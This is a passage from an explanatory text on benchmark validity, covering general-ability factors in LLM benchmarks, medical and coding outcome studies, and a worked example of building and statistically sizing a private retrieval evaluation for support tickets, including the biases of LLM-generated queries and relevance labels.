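Poor discriminant validity can help someone choosing a model. If models rank similarly on nearly all capability tests, they may well rank the same way on an unfamiliar task, and the choice of benchmark hardly matters.

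Factor analysis measures how far this is true. In its simplest form, it gives each model $m$ one number $g_m$ for general ability and approximates the model's score on every benchmark $b$ from it:

$$\text{score}_{m,b}\approx \text{average}_b + l_b\,g_m$$

The loading $l_b$ describes how strongly the benchmark depends on general ability, $g$. A model with a $g$ of 1 has a predicted score of 70 on a benchmark with an average of 60 and a loading of 10, and 35 on one with an average of 30 and a loading of 5. If such predictions are accurate, a single factor explains most of the differences between models.

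Several recent analyses found such a factor. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports that one factor explains 75% of the variance among 156 models on 10 benchmarks. *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) puts the figure at almost 70% and finds signs of up to two smaller factors.

Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, asked what the factor represents. He analyzed the scores of 4,395 open models on 19 multiple-choice tasks, which range from detecting sarcasm to tracking shuffled objects. The average correlation (ρ) between two tasks was 0.64, and one factor explained 72% of the tasks' shared variance. Models with more parameters scored higher on this factor, so Kearns removed the part of each score that size predicts. The average correlation then fell to 0.48,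 which suggests that size accounts for some of the agreement between tasks but that much of it remains.

Kearns concludes that the general factor is a stand-in for a language model's size. In his statistical model, which includes size, three factors replace the dominant one and explain 41%, 36% and 14% of the shared variance. But he also fitted a version that left size out and only transformed the scores, stretching differences near the top and bottom of the scale. It produced nearly the same three factors, which explained 41%, 37% and 14%. The transformation, not the treatment of size, seems to have broken up the dominant factor. Whatever the general factor represents, a general score is useful for choosing between a large model and a small one if larger models are better at everything.

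### Predicting a new benchmark

A factor that describes existing scores well might still fail to predict scores on a new task. Kearns tested this by leaving out one of the 19 tasks at a time. He estimated each model's abilities from the other 18, used the lowest-scoring 80% of models to learn how those abilities relate to the missing task, and predicted the scores of the top 20%. On his transformed scale, the average squared error was 1.16 for his own model, 1.47 for an older method based on principal components, and 3.56 for predictions from model size alone. The difference between the first two could easily be chance (p = 0.64). Scores on other tasks predicted the missing one far better than size did, but his model's error varied from task to task. It was 0.10 for logical deduction and 5.88 for reasoning about times and schedules.

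Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, ran a similar test on tasks closer to paid work. He used 96 model configurations with scores on all 12 benchmarks in a July 2026 leaderboard snapshot. Some of these are the same model with different amounts of reasoning. Four of the benchmarks represent professional work or multi-step jobs, including GDPval, which covers tasks from paid occupations, and Terminal-Bench, where models operate a computer through typed commands.

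Zhu predicted scores on each of the four work benchmarks from scores on the other 11 benchmarks. The average of those 11 explained 77% of the variance, while release timing and model scale explained 46%. Three factors explained 81%, but their advantage over the average disappeared with some prediction methods. The 11 predictors always included the other three work benchmarks, so the result doesn't show that academic exams alone would have predicted work scores as well.

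Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026), in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, collected public scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks, covering 23% of the possible model-benchmark pairs. They hid half of each model's scores and predicted them from the rest using general score levels and two factors, with a median error of 4.6 points. One factor follows overall strength, and the other mostly separates coding and handling long texts from competition mathematics and web research.

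They also report that two factors explain over 90% of the variance in each group of models that have scores on all the same benchmarks. But some of these groups are tiny. The group with 13 benchmarks has only six models, and five factors are always enough to explain all the differences among six models. The prediction error is stronger evidence because it was measured on scores that the method hadn't used.

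Together, these results are a serious reason to doubt that the STS findings apply to language models. STS-B had a ρ of only 0.40 with a film-review task, while pairs of benchmarks in Zhu's data have an average ρ of 0.79. But all these studies test how well benchmarks predict other benchmarks. Benchmarks are worded and scored in similar ways, and Desai and colleagues' results suggest that a shared format alone makes tests agree more. Agreement among benchmarks may therefore overstate how well they predict a customer's experience.

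### Models of similar strength

The company will choose among a few strong models, so it matters whether the general factor can separate those. Zeng and Papailiopoulos checked how often predicted scores put two models in the right order on a benchmark. They report the first four rows below. The last row is an estimate from the others:

| Gap between the models' true scores | Pairs | Correct order |
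|---|---|---|
| Any | 589,830 | 83.8% |
| At least 1 point | 561,283 | 86.3% |
| At least 2 points | 531,498 | 88.0% |
| At least 5 points | 454,090 | 92.1% |
| Less than 5 points | 135,740 | About 56% |

For models less than 5 points apart, the prediction was barely better than a coin toss. The 56% is approximate because the published percentages are medians across benchmarks, not shares of all pairs. Some failures are unavoidable, since models this close may swap ranks on a rerun of the same test. Still, the 83.8% depends heavily on easy comparisons between strong and weak models.

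Zhu's results lead to a similar conclusion. His single average predicted work scores with a typical error of 0.47 standard deviations. If the prediction errors for two models are independent and roughly bell-shaped, a model predicted to lead by one standard deviation will actually score higher about 93% of the time, but a model predicted to lead by 0.2 will do so only 62% of the time.

Much of the general factor also reflects progress over time. In Zhu's data, release date explained about half of the variation in the factor, because newer models tend to be better at everything. When he removed the effect of date from every benchmark, the factor's share of common variance fell from 74.5% to 59.6%, though the size of this drop is very uncertain (interval −5.3 to 32.7 points). The trend doesn't help a company choose between two models from the same month, and for such choices Zhu recommends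 comparing models within one release window.

The factor may also have weakened as developers began to train models specifically for reasoning. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, divided models by period and analysed four benchmarks in each. The first component explained 92% of the variance for models from March 2023 to March 2024, and 64% for those released from September 2024 on. But the first figure comes from eight models and the second from only four. Four models can vary along at most three components, so the first would explain at least a third of the variance even in meaningless data. The decline is a reason to repeat the analysis with more models, but it is only weak evidence that the factor has weakened.

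Nothing here shows that a specialised benchmark would do better among close rivals. It might have the same trouble with noise.

### People who use chatbots for medical questions

Studies of outcomes come closer to testing predictive validity than comparisons between benchmarks do, but most of them test only whether a model helps, without comparing how much different models help.

In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, researchers randomly assigned 68 students to diagnose cases with or without a language model. Students with the model put the correct diagnosis first in 77.5% of cases, compared with 32.4% for students without it. For a case of a rare blood vessel disease, the figures were 85.3% and 0%. This is strong evidence that the model helped with these cases, but it concerns only the level of performance, so a hospital could not use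 it to rank two models.

In the experiment in *Directional AI Advice* (2026), patients who took a chatbot's advice into their medical visits received fewer prescriptions than patients in either comparison group, with significant reductions for antibiotics and traditional Chinese medicines. The experiment used one chatbot, so it provides no ranking of chatbots either.

Exams may miss how cautiously a model recommends medicines. The researchers found that this caution varied widely between models from different developers. GPT-4o, for example, recommended medicines without caution more than half the time. Two models could choose the right drug for every exam question and still differ in how readily they recommend one to a patient. If such advice affects prescriptions, as the experiment suggests, models with equal exam scores could lead to different treatment.

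*Do AI chatbots find what experts would?* (2026) does compare models, using 20 questions from Cochrane reviews, which are systematic summaries of medical evidence. The team posed as a patient, a clinician and a researcher, and asked three chatbots each question four times in each role, for a total of 720 responses. ChatGPT with GPT-5.5 found an average of 63.1% of the studies that the expert reviewers had included, more than Claude Sonnet 5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro. The chatbots found more studies when the team posed as a researcher than as a patient or clinician.

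The effect of the user's role is a small-scale corpus mismatch, because the medical question stayed the same and only the way of asking changed. A benchmark written by researchers could overestimate the quality of the answers patients get. The ranking of the three chatbots can't show whether benchmarks predict performance on this task, because three models have only six possible orders and an unrelated benchmark would match the ranking by chance one time in six.

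### Code that passes its tests

Software provides better evidence about order. SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of 500 reported problems from open-source projects. A model writes a change to the code, which counts as a solution if it passes automated tests. In a real project, a maintainer also has to accept the change.

METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) reports what maintainers thought of such changes. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, had four maintainers from three of the projects review 296 changes by five models, without telling them who had written each one. The maintainers also reviewed 47 changes written by people that the projects had already accepted. They approved only 68% of these, so METR divided the models' approval rates by 0.68 to allow for the maintainers' strictness and inconsistency.

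About half of the models' changes that passed the tests would have been rejected. On average, the adjusted approval rate was 24 percentage points below the test score. METR doesn't treat the gap as a limit on what the models can do, because they had only one attempt, while a human programmer would normally revise the work after feedback.

A gap of 24 points for every model would leave their order unchanged. But the gap apparently varied. These are the numbers of changes that passed the tests, out of 95 problems:

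| Model | Passed the tests |
|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 30 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 51 |
| Claude 4 Opus | 60 |
| GPT-5 | 61 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 63 |

Claude 4 Opus passed the tests on nine more problems than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but METR found minimal improvement in the share of changes that maintainers would accept. Many of Claude 4 Opus's changes now worked but had poor code quality. GPT-5 passed the tests on one more problem than Claude 4 Opus, but METR describes its code quality as substantially weaker than that of the Anthropic models. A lead that small could easily reverse if code quality were also assessed.

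This is a property mismatch, since the maintainers reviewed the same code that the tests checked. But the evidence for a change in the models' order is weak. With 95 problems, a score near 64% has a standard error of about 5 points, so the test scores barely separate the last three models. That problem doesn't apply to the large difference between the oldest model and the newest, and METR says explicitly that it isn't advising against using benchmarks to compare models.

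Tests can also be too strict. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* explains that programmers write tests to check one particular change, so the tests may reject other valid solutions to the same problem. That would disadvantage models that tend to write a different solution. But when METR's maintainers looked at failed changes for 27 problems in its sample, they found only one where the tests had rejected valid work.

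### Whole projects and repeated success

The Remote Labor Index goes further and tests AI agents on real freelance projects. An agent's score is the share of projects in which its work is at least as good as a human professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced the index in October 2025, in *Remote Labor Index*, the best agent scored 2.5%. That figure is over a year old, and it shows only how well the agent performed. Checking whether exams rank agents correctly for freelance work would require scores for many agents on both.

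Exams usually give credit for a single correct answer, while a long project can fail because of one bad step. Requiring repeated success can change how models rank. Suppose model A always fails the same 4% of questions and gets the rest right, while model B has a 2% chance of failing each question on each try. On a single try, B leads by 98% to 96%. If a question counts only after five correct answers in a row, A still scores 96%, but B drops to 0.98⁵, or about 90%. Which model is better for a company depends on the questions its customers ask. If A's 4% includes password resets, many customers will never get a right answer from it, while with B they could ask again.

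## Building and checking an evaluation for a particular use

Suppose the company with the help pages also has 200,000 closed support tickets. Its support staff search them by keyword to see how a colleague solved a similar problem, and the engineer wants to know whether an embedding model would work better. No public benchmark contains these tickets, so the engineer has to build a test.

### The decision and the shortlist

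The engineer starts by writing down the decision that the score will inform. The company will replace its keyword search if a model raises nDCG@10 by at least 0.03, responds within half a second and runs on the company's own servers, which is necessary because the tickets contain customer data. The engineer sets the threshold before seeing any results, even though nobody knows yet how much 0.03 helps a user. With several models and measures available, some comparison will nearly always favour the model that somebody already liked. If people argue about which measure counts after seeing the results, they didn't define the decision clearly enough.

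Public results are good for making a shortlist, and practical limits shorten it before you compare accuracy. Baidya (2026), in *Choosing a Text Embedding Model*, found that the most accurate model in a small comparison took 7 to 14 times as long per query as the open models. It was also available only as an online service, which would rule it out here.

The engineer picks three models that do well on public retrieval datasets resembling support tickets. A longer list would be less likely to miss the best model, but each added model means more labelling and another chance that a model comes first by luck. The engineer then adds a small model that ranks far below the other three on the leaderboard. If it does just as well on the tickets, the leaderboard's order doesn't hold for them, and the shortlist probably left out other good models.

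### Real queries

The company's log has 40,000 searches from the past year. A random sample reflects normal use but contains few rare queries and few failed searches, in which staff opened nothing or immediately reworded the query. Sampling only searches that led to a click would be worse, because it would keep the queries that the keyword search already handles well.

The engineer therefore samples ordinary and failed searches separately. This gives enough failures to study, but the average then needs weights. Suppose 10% of real searches fail, while half of the test queries are failures:

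| Model | Ordinary searches | Failed searches | Plain average | Weighted 90 to 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.450 | **0.570** |
| B | 0.57 | 0.40 | **0.485** | 0.553 |

Model B scores higher than model A on the test as sampled but lower on the company's actual mix of searches. The company might still prefer B if failed searches take up the most staff time, but it should choose the weights before seeing the scores.

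Near-identical queries are another problem. An outage can produce forty searches for the same error in one morning, and the engineer learns little more from them than from one. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) reports that on a reading test where many questions share a passage, the standard error tripled once the calculation accounted for the shared passages. Keeping one query per incident avoids most of the problem.

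### Labels that don't favour one model

Someone now has to decide which tickets would help with each query. Nobody can read all 200,000 tickets for every query, so the engineer pools the top ten results from each of the four models and the keyword search, removes duplicates, shuffles the rest and hides which system found each ticket.

Labelling only the keyword search's results would take less work, but any useful ticket that only an embedding model finds would then count as a mistake. Dietz, Zendel and colleagues (2025) warn in *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* that older test collections have this problem with newer search methods, including embeddings. The engineer can easily detect it by counting the unlabelled tickets in each system's top ten. The count is zero for the five pooled systems, but a model added next year might have three or four. Somebody should label those before comparing scores.

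One person's labels aren't enough either. In *NormasTCU* (2026), a Brazilian Portuguese search dataset, replacing the reference labels with those of one human annotator moved a system from third place to ninth. The engineer asks two support workers to label the same fifty queries and checks whether the models rank in the same order under each person's labels. If the order differs, the labeling instructions are probably too vague, for example about whether a ticket describing the same error in a different product counts as helpful.

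### The measure and the keyword baseline

Staff look through the first ten results and often use several tickets, so nDCG@10 suits the task. If one solved case were always enough, mean reciprocal rank would be better. If a model's score rises but the tickets that staff need stay in the same positions, the measure is poorly chosen.

The comparison should include the keyword search even if everyone expects it to lose. The usual choice is BM25, a formula that gives more weight to rare words and adjusts for document length. It needs no training and can match an error code exactly. *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track* (Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) gives an idea of what to expect from each method. TREC is a long-running series of search evaluations run by the US standards institute NIST. On long, complex queries, BM25 had an nDCG@30 of 0.347, a small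 embedding model 0.403 and the larger Arctic-Embed-L 0.499. SPLADE-v3, a neural model that learns weights for individual words, reached 0.596, and combining it with Arctic-Embed-L gave 0.601.

The best replacement for keyword search may not be a plain embedding model. The baseline also needs a fair setup, because another BM25 entry in the same evaluation scored 0.397, beating the standard one by 0.05, which is more than the improvement the company is looking for. A baseline that scores near zero usually has a software fault, such as splitting "E-403" into pieces.

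### How many queries

To see whether luck in the choice of queries could explain a model's lead, the engineer computes the difference in nDCG for each query and averages these differences. If their standard deviation is $s$ and there are $n$ queries, the 95% interval for the average is about

$$\bar d \pm 1.96\,\frac{s}{\sqrt n}$$

Suppose a model beats the keyword search by 0.03 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.25. With 200 queries, the 95% margin of error is 1.96 × 0.25/√200, or about 0.035. The interval runs from −0.005 to 0.065, so the keyword search could still be slightly better.

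With about 270 queries, the margin shrinks to 0.03 and an observed difference of that size just excludes zero. But if the *true* difference is 0.03, the observed one will be smaller about half the time, so a test of this size would miss the improvement as often as it found it. To find it 80% of the time, the conventional target, the engineer needs

$$n=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,s^2}{\delta^2}=\frac{7.85\times0.25^2}{0.03^2}\approx 545$$

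where $\delta$ is the true difference.

| Queries | Margin of the 95% interval | Chance of detecting a true difference of 0.03 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | ±0.069 | 14% |
| 100 | ±0.049 | 22% |
| 200 | ±0.035 | 40% |
| 270 | ±0.030 | 50% |
| 545 | ±0.021 | 80% |

The standard deviation of 0.25 is a guess until the engineer has run a pilot with perhaps fifty queries. If it were 0.35, the number of queries needed would nearly double, to about 1,070. Sakai (2015), in *Topic set size design*, found that some measures vary much more than others, so switching to another measure also changes the number of queries needed.

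Search researchers traditionally used 50 to 100 queries. Under Sakai's method, 34 queries are enough if the true difference is half a standard deviation, which would be 0.125 here. The company's difference of 0.03 is only 0.12 standard deviations, so detecting it would take many more than 34.

All systems should answer the same queries. If each system's scores have a standard deviation of 0.35, giving the systems different queries requires nearly four times as many queries per system. Miller also recommends shared questions for language models, where random variation between answers adds noise. Embedding models normally return the same vector every time, so rerunning them doesn't help.

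Comparing every pair of systems raises the risk of a false positive. Five systems make ten pairs, and if the tests were independent, the chance of at least one false positive would be 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. Sakai points out an exception that suits this company. If the rule is that one particular model must beat both the keyword search and the cheapest model, each comparison can use the ordinary 5% level. But the engineer has to name that model before the test, perhaps by choosing it on one set of queries and testing it on another.

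### A trial with staff

A model with a higher nDCG may not help staff more, so the winning model gets a limited trial. The trial can use interleaving, which mixes two systems' results in one list and records which system's tickets people open. Interleaving needs relatively few searches, because each search compares both systems, but a click doesn't show that the ticket helped. An A/B test gives one group of staff the new search and leaves the other with the old one. It can record how long cases take and how many customers come back with the same problem.

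The A/B test needs far more data. Suppose 60% of searches now lead to a ticket that staff mark as useful, and the company hopes for 63%. An 80% chance of detecting that increase requires about 4,100 searches per group. At 40,000 searches a year, collecting them for both groups takes about eleven weeks, or longer if a few heavy users account for most of the searches. A company with a tenth of the traffic would do better with interleaving and some interviews.

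If the model scores higher on nDCG but makes no difference in the trial, the engineer should recheck the labels. Perhaps the annotators marked tickets as relevant for describing the same problem, while staff needed tickets that contained a solution.

The test also goes out of date. A new product brings new names and error codes, and a supplier may replace the model. The engineer could repeat the whole evaluation every year, which is easy to plan, or wait for a sign such as a rising share of failed searches, which takes less work but finds problems later. Keeping half of the old queries and adding new ones shows whether the model got worse or the searches got harder. Each new embedding model has to process all 200,000 tickets again, because vectors from different models aren't comparable.

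### Queries and labels from language models

A language model can write hundreds of queries and label their results much more cheaply than support staff can, but it can also introduce both kinds of mismatch. Its queries may not resemble what staff type, and scores based on its labels give credit for tickets the model rates as relevant, whether or not they help to solve a case.

*Towards Understanding Bias in Synthetic Data for Evaluation* (Rahmani, Ramineni and colleagues, 2025) compared 51 real search queries with 31 written by GPT-4 or an older model, T5. The artificial queries were longer, and search systems tended to score higher on them, though the systems' ranking changed less than their scores. *Overview of the TREC 2023 deep learning track* (2025) is more favourable to artificial queries and finds that they produce similar rankings to real ones, but both papers use the same data,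 so it isn't independent support.

A model that writes a query from a ticket may also copy the ticket's wording, which makes the search too easy. In SHELF, the library benchmark with machine-written documents, Bommarito found that an instruction not to use topic words as labels cut copying from 82.2% to 4.4% for one model. But across two models, the share of documents that covered their assigned topics fell by 11.7 points. Preventing copying can therefore produce queries that no longer match their tickets.

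A direct check is to rank the same systems on real and artificial queries and correlate the rankings. *Multilingual and Domain-Agnostic Tip-of-the-Tongue Query Generation for Simulated Evaluation* (2026) does this with 27 systems per language. The company has only five systems, so even a correlation of 0.90 could be due to chance.

There is more evidence about labels, and overall agreement is often high. *A Large-Scale Study of Relevance Assessments with Large Language Models* (Upadhyay, Campos and colleagues, 2024) concluded that labels from UMBRELA, a tool that prompts a language model to judge relevance, could replace human labels for scoring systems at TREC. Two Brazilian Portuguese studies from 2026 also report good agreement. In *NormasTCU*, Kendall's τ between system rankings based on model labels and those based on reference labels was 0.79 to 0.87 when systems were scored by the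 share of relevant results in the top ten. In *Jev-as-a-Judge for Brazilian Portuguese Information Retrieval*, which tests labels from a model called Jev, τ was 0.90 to 0.93 on two datasets. A τ of 0.90 means that 5% of pairs of systems change order.

Agreement is much weaker among the best systems, which are the ones a company would consider. Clarke and Dietz (2024) reanalysed the TREC results behind the favourable conclusion in *LLM-based Relevance Assessment Still Can't Replace Human Relevance Assessment*. Across all 75 systems, τ was 0.89, but among the top 20 it was 0.51, so about a quarter of the pairs within the top 20 changed order.

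The 2025 results look similar. The same ten entries rank highest under human and automatic labels, but 11 of the 45 pairs among them are reversed, which also gives a τ of 0.51. Some of the reversals in both years are probably noise, since people judged only 27 queries in 2024 and 22 in 2025, and the leading scores were close. Human labels from another 22 queries might have reordered the top ten too.

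Rahmani and colleagues estimate that GPT-4's labels raised nDCG by 0.21 on average, which wouldn't change the ranking of systems if they all gained equally. A bias toward particular systems is more harmful. GPT-4's labels raised the scores of systems that used GPT by an extra 0.032 in mean average precision, and by an extra 0.018 in nDCG, though the nDCG difference could be chance. A bias of this size could decide a comparison in which the company is looking for a difference of 0.03.

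The bias gets worse if the search system and the judge use the same method. Clarke and Dietz simulated this by reordering every system's results with UMBRELA's labels and then scoring them with the same labels. Twelve systems scored above 0.95, while human labels gave them 0.68 to 0.72. Among the top five, τ fell to −0.40. The reordering did improve the results according to human labels, so the company might reasonably use a language model to reorder its search results, but it shouldn't use the same model to grade them.

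Language models also label some embedding tasks less accurately than people do. El Assadi and colleagues gave nine language models the same reranking, classification and similarity items as their human annotators. The models scored 76.1%, and the annotators scored 81.2%.

For the ticket search, a sensible compromise is to use artificial queries to find faults early, and real queries with human labels to make the final choice. Dietz and colleagues describe a similar arrangement at the design company Canva, whose developers can't look at users' private files. A language model generates a document, some similar and dissimilar ones, and a query that someone might use to find the original document. Anonymised statistics about real users keep the generated examples realistic, and developers then test promising changes with interleaving and A/B tests.

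Staff who are asked to check a model's labels instead of writing their own may accept the labels without really checking. Dietz and colleagues suggest inserting deliberate mistakes to see whether anyone notices. It's simpler to have staff label a sample without seeing the model's answers.

### The construct-validity checklist

After reviewing language-model benchmarks, Bean and colleagues drew up a checklist that covers many of the mistakes above. Which of its eight headings would have exposed the problem with using STS to choose embedding models?

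| Recommendation | What it asks for | Would it have exposed the STS problem? |
|---|---|---|
| Define the phenomenon | A precise definition, its limits, and separate scores for its parts | Partly. STS defined similarity, but stating its limits would have shown that it doesn't cover search or classification |
| Measure only the phenomenon | Checks on unrelated skills, answer formats and automatic scoring | Yes, if applied to cosine, since merely rescaling some embeddings changes their scores |
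| Use representative data | Items that represent the whole task, with quality checks | Yes, for the texts, which are mostly news and captions |
| Acknowledge the limits of reused data | A record of where items come from and how they changed | Partly. It would have drawn attention to how the organisers selected existing sentences |
| Prepare for contamination | Tests for leaked items, and a hidden set | No |
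| Use statistics to compare models | Sample sizes and uncertainty estimates | No. A precise score can still reward the wrong thing |
| Analyse errors | Common failures and their causes | Probably. Many lost points would have come from the order of dissimilar pairs |
| Justify construct validity | Relevance to real uses, reasons for the task and measure, and comparisons with similar tests | Yes, if the justification included results from real tasks |

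The last item is the most important one for STS, but a designer could satisfy it with a plausible argument and no data. None of the eight items explicitly requires ranking models on both the benchmark and a downstream task. Reimers and colleagues did that for STS four years after the first contest, and Wang and colleagues did it on a larger scale ten years after the contest.

The checklist is also meant mainly for people who create benchmarks, but other researchers turned STS into a general test of embeddings. Anyone who adopts a benchmark for a new purpose should therefore go through the checklist again with that purpose in mind.

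Bean and colleagues apply the list to GSM8K, a set of school math problems meant to test reasoning. They approve of its newly written questions and repeated runs, but point out that a model can reason correctly and still get the answer wrong because of an arithmetic mistake. The ticket test could have a similar flaw if one model cuts off long tickets and another doesn't, because the score would then partly measure how the engineer split the texts.

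### When a private test is worth the cost

Labelling takes the most work. If the five systems' top tens contain about 20 different tickets per query and each label takes half a minute, labelling 200 queries takes 33 hours and labelling 545 takes 91. Labelling only the top five results from each system would roughly halve the work per query and leave time for more queries, but it would give less information about the lower results. Sakai recommends working out this trade-off before building the test.

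A very small private test may be no better than a leaderboard. Suppose two models truly differ by 0.02 on the tickets, again with a standard deviation of 0.25. With 20 queries, the better model scores higher about 64% of the time. A public benchmark with a ρ of 0.40 ranks pairs of models correctly equally often. It takes about 130 queries to match a benchmark with a ρ of 0.83, which ranks about 82% of pairs correctly.

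Public benchmarks would be right less often about the similar models on a shortlist. Still, an engineer who has time to test only 20 queries should trust a large public test on similar texts over those 20 results.

A small test can still catch a serious failure. Fifty queries are enough to detect a difference of 0.10 about 80% of the time, so they would probably reveal that a model can't handle the company's product names or cuts off most tickets.

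A public benchmark is good enough if its queries and documents are like the company's, the leading model is well ahead, and switching later would be cheap. The case for a private test is stronger if the texts are unusual or missing a result could do serious harm, as in a search for safety reports. If two models score within 0.005 of each other on 200 queries, the interval for the difference runs from about −0.03 to 0.04, so the test doesn't show which is better. The company could pay for hundreds more labels to find out, or it could take the cheaper model and spend the money on writing clearer tickets.
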